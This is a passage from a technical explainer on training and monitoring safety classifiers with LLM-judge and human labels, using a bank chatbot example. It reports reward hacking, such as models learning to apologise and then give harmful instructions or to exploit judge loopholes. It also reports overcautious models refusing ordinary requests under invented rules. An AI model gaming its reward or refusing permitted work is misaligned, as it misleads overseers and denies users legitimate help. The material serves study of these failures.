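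| Update | A's share of draws after a long run of correct labels | Labels for A to draw level after 1,000 biased ones | After 10,000 biased ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rate 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| Discounted, rate 0.05 | 88% | 970 | 1,280 |
| Fixed-Share, rate 0.05 | 80% | 700 | 700 |
| AEGIS perturbation as printed, rate 0.26 | 60% | 55 | 55 |

Faster recovery means following the worse expert more often in normal times. This adds about half a mistake per 100 messages at 88%, and 1.6 at 60%. For a bank whose judge or traffic changes a few times a year, discounting looks like a sensible compromise. The printed AEGIS formula discounts past evidence so fast that it hardly uses it.

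Theorists measure these methods by *tracking regret*, which compares the system with the best sequence of experts instead of the best single one. According to *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), Fixed-Share keeps tracking regret to the order of √(ST log(KT/S)) when the best sequence consists of S stretches, each with one expert. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives a similar rate. With three classifiers, 10,000 messages and one change, this bound is about four times the bound for a single best expert, ignoring constants. But these bounds also measure losses against the labels the system receives. Forgetting helps once a bad judge is gone, but while the judge is still there, it makes the system follow whichever classifier the judge currently favours more promptly.

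The bank could also reset the weights whenever the feedback changes, if it knows when that happens. It will know when it replaces a judge, but perhaps not when a provider quietly updates the model behind one. Wu and colleagues detect changes by comparing recent error rates with earlier ones, and declare a change when the rise exceeds

√(½ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × ln(1/δ))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of earlier and recent cases and δ, set at 0.001, limits false alarms. In the example, B's disagreement rate rises from 6% to 12% when correct labels replace the biased ones. Detecting a rise of that size with this rather cautious test would take about 1,900 labels on each side of the change.

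The quickest repair is to undo the bad labels' effect on the weights, just as the bank can erase one customer's influence. If the bank has kept each classifier's label for every case, along with the feedback and its source, it can remove a faulty judge's feedback or correct it. The record needn't include any of the customer's text. However, the bank has to discover the fault first, and when the judge makes the same mistake as the leading classifier, there is no disagreement to investigate. Finding such a mistake takes labels from another source, such as the compliance team.

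## What judge errors do to a model trained by reinforcement learning

The bank can subtract a faulty judge's labels from the expert weights because the classifiers never changed. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so the bank would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and retrain it to undo the faulty judge's effect.

Judge errors can also do more damage here, because training can change what the model writes. If a judge passes replies that apologise and then explain how to split a payment, a chatbot trained on its scores can start writing such replies, even if it rarely did so before.

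### One step of GRPO

GRPO, the method that DynaGuard's developers used, compares each response's reward with the rewards of the whole group of responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot for help moving £30,000 past the limit unnoticed, and the model writes eight responses. The judge returns a probability of harm for each, and the reward is 1 minus that probability. The last column shows the result if the reward is instead 1 for any probability below 50% and 0 otherwise.

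| Response | Probability of harm | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusals that explain how to request a higher limit | 0.02 each | 0.98 each | +0.66 each | +0.54 each |
| A plain refusal | 0.04 | 0.96 | +0.61 | +0.54 |
| An apology, then instructions for splitting the payment | 0.06 | 0.94 | +0.55 | +0.54 |
| Hints about using several accounts | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.14 | +0.54 |
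| An outline of how to split the payment | 0.60 | 0.40 | −1.01 | −1.62 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.94 | 0.06 | −1.99 | −1.62 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The optimiser adjusts the parameters to make tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely and tokens in the other responses less likely. To keep each step small, GRPO typically stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by about a fifth, for example from 0.50 to 0.60. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original version.

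The judge confidently mistakes the apologetic reply for a safe one, so training reinforces it almost as strongly as a proper refusal. The probability reward does discourage the hints, which the yes/no reward treats as equal to a refusal.

If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when the judge correctly approves eight good responses or rejects eight bad ones, and also when it mistakenly approves eight bad ones. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling eight responses to each prompt before training and dropping the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

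A yes/no reward has its largest effect when one response differs from the rest. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses to a prompt, that response gets an advantage of +2.47, compared with +0.35 for each accepted response if the judge accepts seven. A wrongly accepted response therefore has the most effect on prompts where the model usually fails.

Random errors by the judge mostly cancel out over many prompts, so they only slow training. If the judge has a 10% chance of mislabeling each response, 57% of groups of eight safe responses will contain at least one false alarm, but the false alarms fall on different kinds of response each time. Consistent errors do more damage because they all push the model the same way. For example, a judge that passes every set of harmful instructions containing an apology will train the model to apologize while giving harmful instructions.

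### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens over a long training run. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for people. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, and then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising during training, but the large model's score rose and then fell. This is *overoptimisation*. The following curve fitted the results well:

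true score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's response probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and it falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

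Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the decline in true score milder, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for this.

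Sometimes there is no early gain. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, with rewards from judges that were not given the correct answers. With one three-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the worst judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, but even with the best of them accuracy stayed flat. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so for that model the judge was the problem. The smaller model made no clear gain even with this reward.

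A stronger judge may not reveal the decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, using gpt-oss-120b's scores as the standard of truth. For models trained with non-reasoning judges, those scores showed the familiar rise and then fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well, but they did so by refusing ordinary requests under invented usage rules and then declaring the refusal appropriate. This also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred one such model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The bank should therefore have people read some of a trained chatbot's replies, however well a second judge rates them.

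### Rewards designed for safety

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels about harm with a language model's. The model chose the less harmful of two responses according to one of 16 short principles, picked at random each time. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Overoptimisation appeared here too, as models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

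Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also separates the two, but it uses an existing moderation service's harm score on harmful prompts and a general reward model on harmless ones. This gave a better balance than a single preference score for all prompts.

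The principles in *Constitutional AI* left the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's rules into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. An LLM grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the reward adds these up with weights w:

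total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The method has only about 20 weights, which take a few minutes to fit on a laptop. The bank could adopt it by adding the statement "recommends a particular investment" and refitting the weights, without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But the method needs an accurate grader. The largest one Mu and colleagues tried judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

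The easiest way for a model to get a high safety score is to refuse requests. The Qwen3Guard researchers rewarded a four-billion-parameter model whenever their guard classifier labelled its output safe, and its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The guard may have labelled every output correctly, since a refusal is safe. When the researchers added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the resulting model's responses safe, but a larger general model rated only 86.5% safe.

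*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar remedy in the style of Mu and colleagues' rules. On sensitive but acceptable prompts, a safe reply earns 0.5 points and answering the question earns another 1.0. Telling the judge to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases may not be enough. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) prints the scores that a judge with this instruction gave to four responses to a harmless request. The refusal got 2.0 points, second only to the best answer's 2.5, so training would have made refusals more likely.

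### Jev as the reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, checked a safety judge's errors before training and then measured their effects during training. Their main judge was Jev. They called a verdict confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%, a threshold they set on 100 separate cases.

People had labelled 267 of the test responses harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless response. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, and WildGuard missed 16. Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three if its errors had been independent of Jev's. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful responses and again never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses but left 63% of all responses for a stronger judge to check.

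Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. Each run had 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step, or 76,800 responses in all. The reward was 1 minus the probability of harm on harmful prompts, and 1 minus the probability of refusal on the others.

They measured *passed harm*, the share of all responses to harmful prompts that the judge confidently passed as safe even though they were harmful. They used Qwen3Guard to label which responses were harmful, and its labels did not affect the reward. The table compares Llama's passed harm in the first 50 steps with that in steps 150 to 299.

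| Reward from Jev | Harmful responses | Passed harm | Share of harm that Jev passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

Passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so its confident misses made up a growing share of the harm that remained. In run 2, their share of all harm rose from an eighth to almost a third.

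When Lee and colleagues used the same judge's yes/no verdict as the reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points. One likely reason is that the model learns less from a yes/no reward. On harmful prompts, 92% of the groups had eight identical rewards, and so gave no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. With about 13 harmful prompts per step, that leaves one useful group instead of three or four. Lee and colleagues add that the useful groups give an oversized signal because their rewards vary more. That seems doubtful, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the difference.

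With yes/no verdicts from a different judge, GPT-4o mini, passed harm also rose on Llama, but not significantly, and it fell slightly on Qwen. The yes/no form may therefore not be the whole explanation. When Lee and colleagues split the results for Jev's yes/no verdicts by topic, the increase was statistically significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, about a tenth of the harmful ones. Passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on those prompts and by 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. However, they made this split only after the experiment, and they found no significant change on the health prompts when they used their second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b.

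A second reference judge proved useful when WildGuard's probability was the reward. Passed harm stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard's labels but rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b's, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of them. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for, like the apologetic reply in the bank example. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

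This table shows Llama's attack success, refusals and helpfulness at the end of training. A slash separates the two runs. Attack success is the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The win rate is how often gpt-oss-120b chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on ordinary requests.

| Reward | Attack success | Refusals of safe prompts (XSTest) | Refusals of borderline prompts (OR-Bench-Hard) | Win rate |
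|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 6.0% / 7.2% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 23% / 34% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | 16.3% / 16.7% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 28% / 34% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 6.8% / 8.0% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59% / 53% |

The plain probability reward made the model safer but much less helpful. Its average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. On harmless prompts, the reward depended only on whether the model had refused, so a short answer scored as well as a full one. Adding a helpfulness score from Jev fixed this on Llama. On Qwen, it raised the win rate from 17% and 20% to 44% and 47%, still below the original model.

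Over-refusal was worse on Qwen than on Llama. With the plain probability reward, Qwen's refusals of borderline prompts rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. Having GPT-4o mini label the responses Jev was unsure about didn't solve the problem on either model. On Llama, this labeling raised refusals of borderline prompts to 50% and 39% without clearly reducing attack success.

The yes/no reward looks acceptable in the table, apart from its win rate, even though passed harm rose. Lee and colleagues conclude that it would have been approved on benchmarks alone. That slightly overstates the case, because the model's score on StrongREJECT, a second test of harmful requests, worsened from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022. But a company could easily overlook a change that small.

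Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. These included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of the 60 were harmful according to the final human labels, so Qwen3Guard had overstated how much harm Jev had passed, by seven to nine times according to Lee and colleagues.

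The final labels identified ten confident misses in the whole sample. GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one, so a stronger judge would have been little help, at least on these ten. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.21, and never both labelled the same confident miss harmful, so many of these responses were probably borderline.

Nobody audited the runs with the yes/no reward. If most of Qwen3Guard's flags there were also wrong, the real increase in passed harm could be far smaller than 1.5 points. Jev's yes/no verdicts were tested only on Llama. Both models were small, at seven and eight billion parameters, and each main condition had just two runs, which often differed widely. Within one run that used the probability reward, attack success was 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. The bank could reasonably prefer probability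 rewards to yes/no rewards on this evidence, but it would need to test its own judge and model.

### Which mistakes a model exploits

A judge can have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first from two quantities that can be measured before training:

exposure = responses per step × share that contain the flaw × chance that the judge accepts it

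Suppose the bank's model writes 256 responses per step. If 2% of them contain apologetic instructions and the judge passes 60% of those, the model is rewarded for about 3.1 of these responses per step. If 0.3% contain a made-up legal excuse and the judge passes 90% of those, it is rewarded for about 0.7. The model should exploit the apology first, although the judge passes a larger share of the excuses.

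Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, where the flaws were empty or meaningless answers that judges sometimes marked correct. Of their 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

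However, the researchers had deliberately trained the models to produce these flaws occasionally. The original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the three runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. Exposure also predicts only the first flaw, and in several runs a flaw that the judge accepted more often later became dominant.

In Lyu and colleagues' study, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. Wang, by contrast, found that better judges were fooled less. The results may differ because the studies looked at different kinds of mistakes. Wang's examples of answers that fooled a judge are fluent but wrong solutions, much like a model's ordinary mistakes. The flaws that Lyu and colleagues studied almost never appear in ordinary answers, so a judge can be accurate on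 those answers and still accept the flaws. Their more accurate judge accepted two of the meaningless answers on over 60% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted them on 13% and 37%.

The bank should therefore test its judge on many examples of both rare kinds of bad response and typical responses from the model it plans to train. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the developers had tuned until it agreed with people on 80% of a small sample. On the full set, it agreed with them 51.9% of the time. The system in that paper used the judge's scores to rewrite prompts rather than to train a model, but it still learned to fill its explanations with keywords that raised its scores.

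### Human and AI labels compared

Mu and colleagues come closest to directly comparing human and AI safety labels. Annotators who had worked with OpenAI's rules for months rated responses to the same safety prompts used to train the model that learned from the LLM grader. Researchers then judged the trained models without knowing which was which.

| Source of safety feedback | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
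|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human annotators | 100% | 84.7% |
| LLM grader with rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human labels was the safest but also refused the most harmless requests. The human ratings were used to train a reward model, while the grader's scores went straight into the reward, so the extra refusals don't show that the annotators were worse at labelling. After the first run on human data, the model refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which a needless refusal got a low rating, so the individual ratings could all have been right.

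*Constitutional AI* doesn't cleanly compare human and LLM feedback either. Its model was almost never evasive, unlike earlier models trained on human harm labels. But the researchers had told the earlier workers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive ones, and the models also had different starting points. A fair test would give people and an LLM judge the same responses and the same written rules, then train on each set of labels in the same way.

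The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and says it isn't yet clear in which areas AI feedback gives better results. If human safety labels are also noisy but low in bias, they have an advantage in reinforcement learning, because noise mostly cancels over many prompts and bias doesn't. But the book puts the cost of a human preference label at about $1 or more, compared with under a cent for an AI label. At that price, having people label each response once in one of Lee and colleagues' runs would cost at least $76,800, while Jev's fees came to about $2.

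Human labels may also be quite biased. Crowdworkers who favour evasive answers make the same mistake repeatedly, as did some of OpenAI's annotators, who recommended a US suicide hotline to users everywhere. Agreement between annotators would at least show how noisy their labels are, but most major papers on training with human feedback don't report it, according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

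## Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

The bank's compliance team can label perhaps 200 messages a day, while an automated judge can label all 10,000. The judge's labels may lead the bank to choose the wrong classifier, but with only 200 human labels a day, it takes a long time to tell which of two similar classifiers is better. Methods that combine the two sources differ mainly in which messages people review, which determines which of the judge's mistakes people can find.

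### Escalating uncertain cases

The simplest arrangement lets the judge decide when it is confident and pass on the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to set the confidence threshold so that the judge agrees with people at a chosen rate, say 90%, on the cases it keeps:

1. People label a calibration set, usually 500 cases in their experiments, and the judge labels the same cases with a confidence for each.
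2. Starting from a threshold near 1, count the n cases above it and the k on which the judge disagrees with people.
3. Find the highest true disagreement rate R that is still plausible, meaning the largest R for which a binomial variable with n trials and rate R has a probability of at least δ of being k or less.
4. Lower the threshold step by step until R exceeds the limit of 10%, then keep the last threshold that passed.

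With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge then meets the target on new cases of the same kind. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the judge makes 12 mistakes on the 200 cases above a threshold of 0.95. R is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.90, the judge makes 27 mistakes on 300 cases, or 9%, but R is 11.5%, which is above the target, so the bank would stay at 0.95.

The allowance for chance matters a good deal in practice. Jung and colleagues repeated their experiments on 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method tried a small model first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and left a case undecided if no model's confidence was high enough.

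| Task and target | Method | Cases decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, trusting its stated confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set on the plain error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| | Three judges, rule above | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, trusting its stated confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | GPT-4, threshold set on the plain error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
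| | Three judges, rule above | 63.2% | 91.0% |

These models are now old and were judging quality, not safety, but the undecided share still shows a practical difficulty. If the bank's judge left 37% of messages undecided, the team would have 3,700 to review each day. Ignoring them would be worse, because the expert weights would then depend only on easy messages.

A more serious problem is that people never see the judge's confident misses. The guarantee covers only average agreement, so the earlier judge, which passes every message and is 95% accurate, would meet a 90% target while missing every violation. The bank could apply the rule to "safe" verdicts alone and limit disagreement to 1%. Passing that test would take at least 230 confident "safe" verdicts with no disagreements, and the limit would still allow about 95 missed violations among 9,500 passed messages. The audit of Jev found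 this weakness in a real judge, and a stronger judge did not help with most of Jev's confident misses.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes a different trigger, which sends a case to a person when several judges disagree. Dussert hasn't tested it yet. It should catch some mistakes that one judge makes confidently, but not mistakes that all the judges share.

### Random audits with a correction

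To find confident misses, people have to label some messages regardless of the judge's confidence. Suppose they label a random fraction q of all messages. On the messages they don't label, each expert gets the loss implied by the judge's label. On the audited ones, it gets

corrected loss = judge loss + (human loss − judge loss) / q

The second term appears with probability q and is divided by q, so on average it equals the human loss minus the judge loss. The judge loss therefore cancels, and the corrected loss equals the human loss on average, however biased the judge is.

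For example, suppose the judge wrongly passes 50 replies that apologise and then explain how to split a payment. Classifier A flags all of them and B passes all of them. At q = 2%, reviewers audit one of the 50 on average:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge loss on the 49 other replies | 49 | 0 |
| Corrected loss on the audited reply | 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.02 = −49 | 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.02 = 50 |
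| Total | 0 | 50 |
| Total if people had labelled all 50 | 0 | 50 |

The drawback is noise, because in some weeks the audit will pick none of this group of replies and in others it will pick three. A single audited label also changes the weights sharply. At a learning rate of 0.05, a corrected loss of 50 removes 92% of B's weight, so the bank would have to lower the rate to about 0.001.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied expert advice with few labels. Without a judge, the update uses the human loss divided by q on labelled cases and zero on the others. With m labels over T rounds, the regret bound becomes T√(2 ln K / m). For the bank's three classifiers, 200 labels in 10,000 messages give a bound of about 1,050 extra mistakes, compared with 148 if people labelled all 10,000.

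Statisticians call the correction *prediction-powered inference*, and companies already use it to evaluate products. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) compared three versions of a search system using 8,400 judge labels and 100 human labels that took experts two hours to produce. The corrected estimates distinguished the versions, while the judge's scores alone did not because they were too high for all three.

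### When the judge's labels help

The correction removes the judge's bias, but the judge is worth including only if it also reduces the noise. To choose between two experts, the bank needs the difference between their losses. This difference is zero when the experts give the same label and +1 or −1 when they disagree, since one is then right and the other wrong. The judge gets the sign wrong on a share r of the messages where the experts disagree.

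The bank can also multiply the judge's loss by a factor λ (lambda) in both places where it appears in the formula. As *PPI++* (2023) shows for a wide class of estimates, the result stays unbiased for any fixed λ. For small q, the noise is proportional to the average squared gap between the human difference and λ times the judge's difference:

(1 − r)(1 − λ)² + r(1 + λ)²

This equals 1 when the judge is not used (λ = 0). Its minimum is 4r(1 − r), at λ = 1 − 2r.

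| Judge wrong where the experts disagree (r) | Best λ | Variance compared with human labels alone | What 200 human labels are worth | Variance if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 19% | 1,053 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 36% | 556 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 64% | 313 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 96% | 208 | 160% |

A judge with r above 25% increases the variance if the bank uses it at full strength. This rate can be far higher than the judge's overall error rate. In the earlier example of a judge that shares most of classifier B's mistakes, the judge errs on 10% of all messages but on about 42% of those where A and B disagree (assuming A's errors are independent of both). Even at the optimal strength, its labels would reduce the variance by only 3%, so the bank could drop the judge from this comparison with very little loss of precision.

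*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of human labels, however many judge labels are added. In the paper's experiments, larger gains appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones. This limit applies to measuring one model's accuracy, and the gain can be larger when comparing two. For example, if two experts and a judge each err independently on 10% of messages, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1.6 for measuring one expert's accuracy and by 2.8 for comparing the two experts.

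Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, build the same correction into an algorithm that learns only about the option it picks. They prove that the correction reduces regret whenever the automated scores correlate with the true ones for some inferior option, even if the automated scores rank the options wrongly. The proof assumes normally distributed scores. The automated scores collected beforehand must also come from the same population as the live ones, which is doubtful for a bank whose customers' questions change.

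### Choosing which messages to label

A uniform audit uses most of its labels on messages that can't affect the weights. In the shared-error example, classifiers A and B disagree on about 18% of messages. The bank learns as much about which is better by labelling 100 messages drawn at random from that 18% as by labelling 550 drawn from all traffic. This gain is bigger than most judges would provide and comes at no extra cost.

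*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) gives a rule for when to collect a label. If experts holding a share x of the total weight vote "unsafe", the system collects a label with probability of about 4x(1 − x) and divides the losses by that probability. With three equally weighted experts and a two-to-one vote, the probability is 89%. It falls to 9% if the dissenting expert holds only 2.4% of the weight, and is close to zero if all agree. The regret bound is the same as for labelling everything.

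If one expert is better by a margin Δ in every round, the rule needs roughly √T / Δ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a margin of four percentage points, this is fewer than one label per message only if the stream has more than about 390,000 messages. The rule also almost never selects messages for labeling when all the experts agree. Those labels aren't needed to choose between experts, but without them the rule won't reveal a violation that every expert passes.

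Wei and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the best expert depends on the prompt. For example, one classifier might be better on transfers and another on investments. They describe each prompt by d numbers, learn d numbers per expert, and have at most m labels for T prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret bound is of order dT/√m, so four times as many labels halve it. No algorithm can improve this bound by more than a factor of about √d.

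The labels arrive at regular intervals. For each one, the algorithm chooses from all the unlabelled prompts so far and picks the one that adds most to what the labelled prompts cover (the one that most increases the determinant of their covariance matrix). If the bank had labelled hundreds of questions about transfers and none about mortgages, the next label would probably go to an earlier mortgage question. If the algorithm could label only the latest prompt, an opponent could send unrepresentative prompts whenever a label was due, and the system would learn nothing useful about the rest.

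Wei and colleagues tested this on the GPT-4-graded Nectar dataset, with six models, 60,000 prompts and d = 40. The table gives total regret, so lower is better.

| Labels | All models graded, looking back | All models graded, current prompt only | Chosen model graded, looking back | Chosen model graded, current prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
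| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back reduced regret by 5% to 28% when a label graded only the model that had answered. When a label graded all six models, looking back made little difference, and with 1,000 or 2,000 labels the results were slightly worse. The bank's labels are of this second kind, since one correct label grades every classifier. The bank would also have to store customers' messages in case someone wanted to label them later, so looking back does not seem worth the effort there.

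Judge calls can be rationed too. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) consider a judge whose score for the same item varies from one call to the next. Their algorithm gives the next call to the item with the largest variance divided by the number of calls so far. If the verdict on one message is equally likely to go either way and the verdict on another changes one time in fifty, the first gets about 93 of every 100 calls. For the same worst-case error, the method needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternative. But "error" here means distance from the judge's own average score. A judge that is wrong in the same way every time has no variance, so the items it gets wrong receive the fewest calls. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) put judge calls and human labels under one budget, and send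 people the items on which the chosen judges leave the most uncertainty.

### Waiting for enough evidence

Because feedback is scarce and unreliable, LiSA, the Google guardrail that turns user reports into written rules, doesn't apply a broad rule until it has enough support. A rule with s supporting and c contradicting cases takes effect only when the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) reaches 0.55.

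Suppose the bank's reports produce the rule "Questions about why the limit exists are safe." With four supporting cases and no contradictions, the quantile is 0.549, so the rule just fails. A fifth supporting case raises it to 0.61. If one case contradicts the rule, six supporting cases give only 0.53, and a seventh raises it to 0.57. With two contradictions, the rule needs about nine supporting cases to pass.

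Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three sets of privacy and safety cases, then flipped some of the reported labels at random. The scores are average F1 on separate test cases:

| Method | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad rules, used immediately | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

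The evidence requirement explains most of LiSA's resistance to wrong labels. Without it, LiSA's score with 20% of labels flipped fell to 0.854. Requiring a high share of supporting cases, however few there were, gave 0.883. When reports were correct, the requirement hardly mattered, and narrow rules for situations where similar cases had different labels helped more. LiSA uses those narrow rules without requiring a minimum amount of evidence.

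LiSA seems to count evidence too generously. It groups all the mistakes reported in a day, and a language model writes up to three broad rules from the group. Each rule starts with credit for every report in the group that has the same label, even one about an unrelated subject. Six reports of wrongly blocked messages could therefore give a permissive rule about transfers s = 6 on its first day, even if only one report concerned transfers. The bank should count only the cases that a rule covers.

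### What users don't report

Independent flips are also easier to handle than correlated or systematic errors, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may occur in real reports. Their simulation also generated a report for every mistake the system made, but real users would never report them all.

Selective reporting can reverse a comparison even if every report is correct. Suppose two classifiers each moderate the bank's chatbot for a day, with 500 violations among 10,000 messages. Customers report 20% of wrongly blocked messages but only 1% of the violations that get through:

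| | Strict classifier | Permissive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Violations passed | 50 | 300 |
| Safe messages blocked | 380 | 190 |
| True errors | 430 | 490 |
| Expected reports | 76.5 | 41 |

The permissive classifier makes more mistakes, and worse ones, but attracts about half as many reports. Collecting more reports only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. If the bank knew the two reporting rates, it could divide the report counts by them and recover the true totals on average. But the estimates would be noisy, because it would be multiplying about three reports a day by 100, and if nobody ever reports a certain kind of violation, this correction can't recover it.

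Labels from escalation have a similar bias, since they come from the messages that are hard for the judge. The bank can correct for this only if it gave every message some known chance of selection. Reports are still useful for finding what kinds of mistake exist, but the bank shouldn't use them to estimate how common those mistakes are.

### When the judge changes

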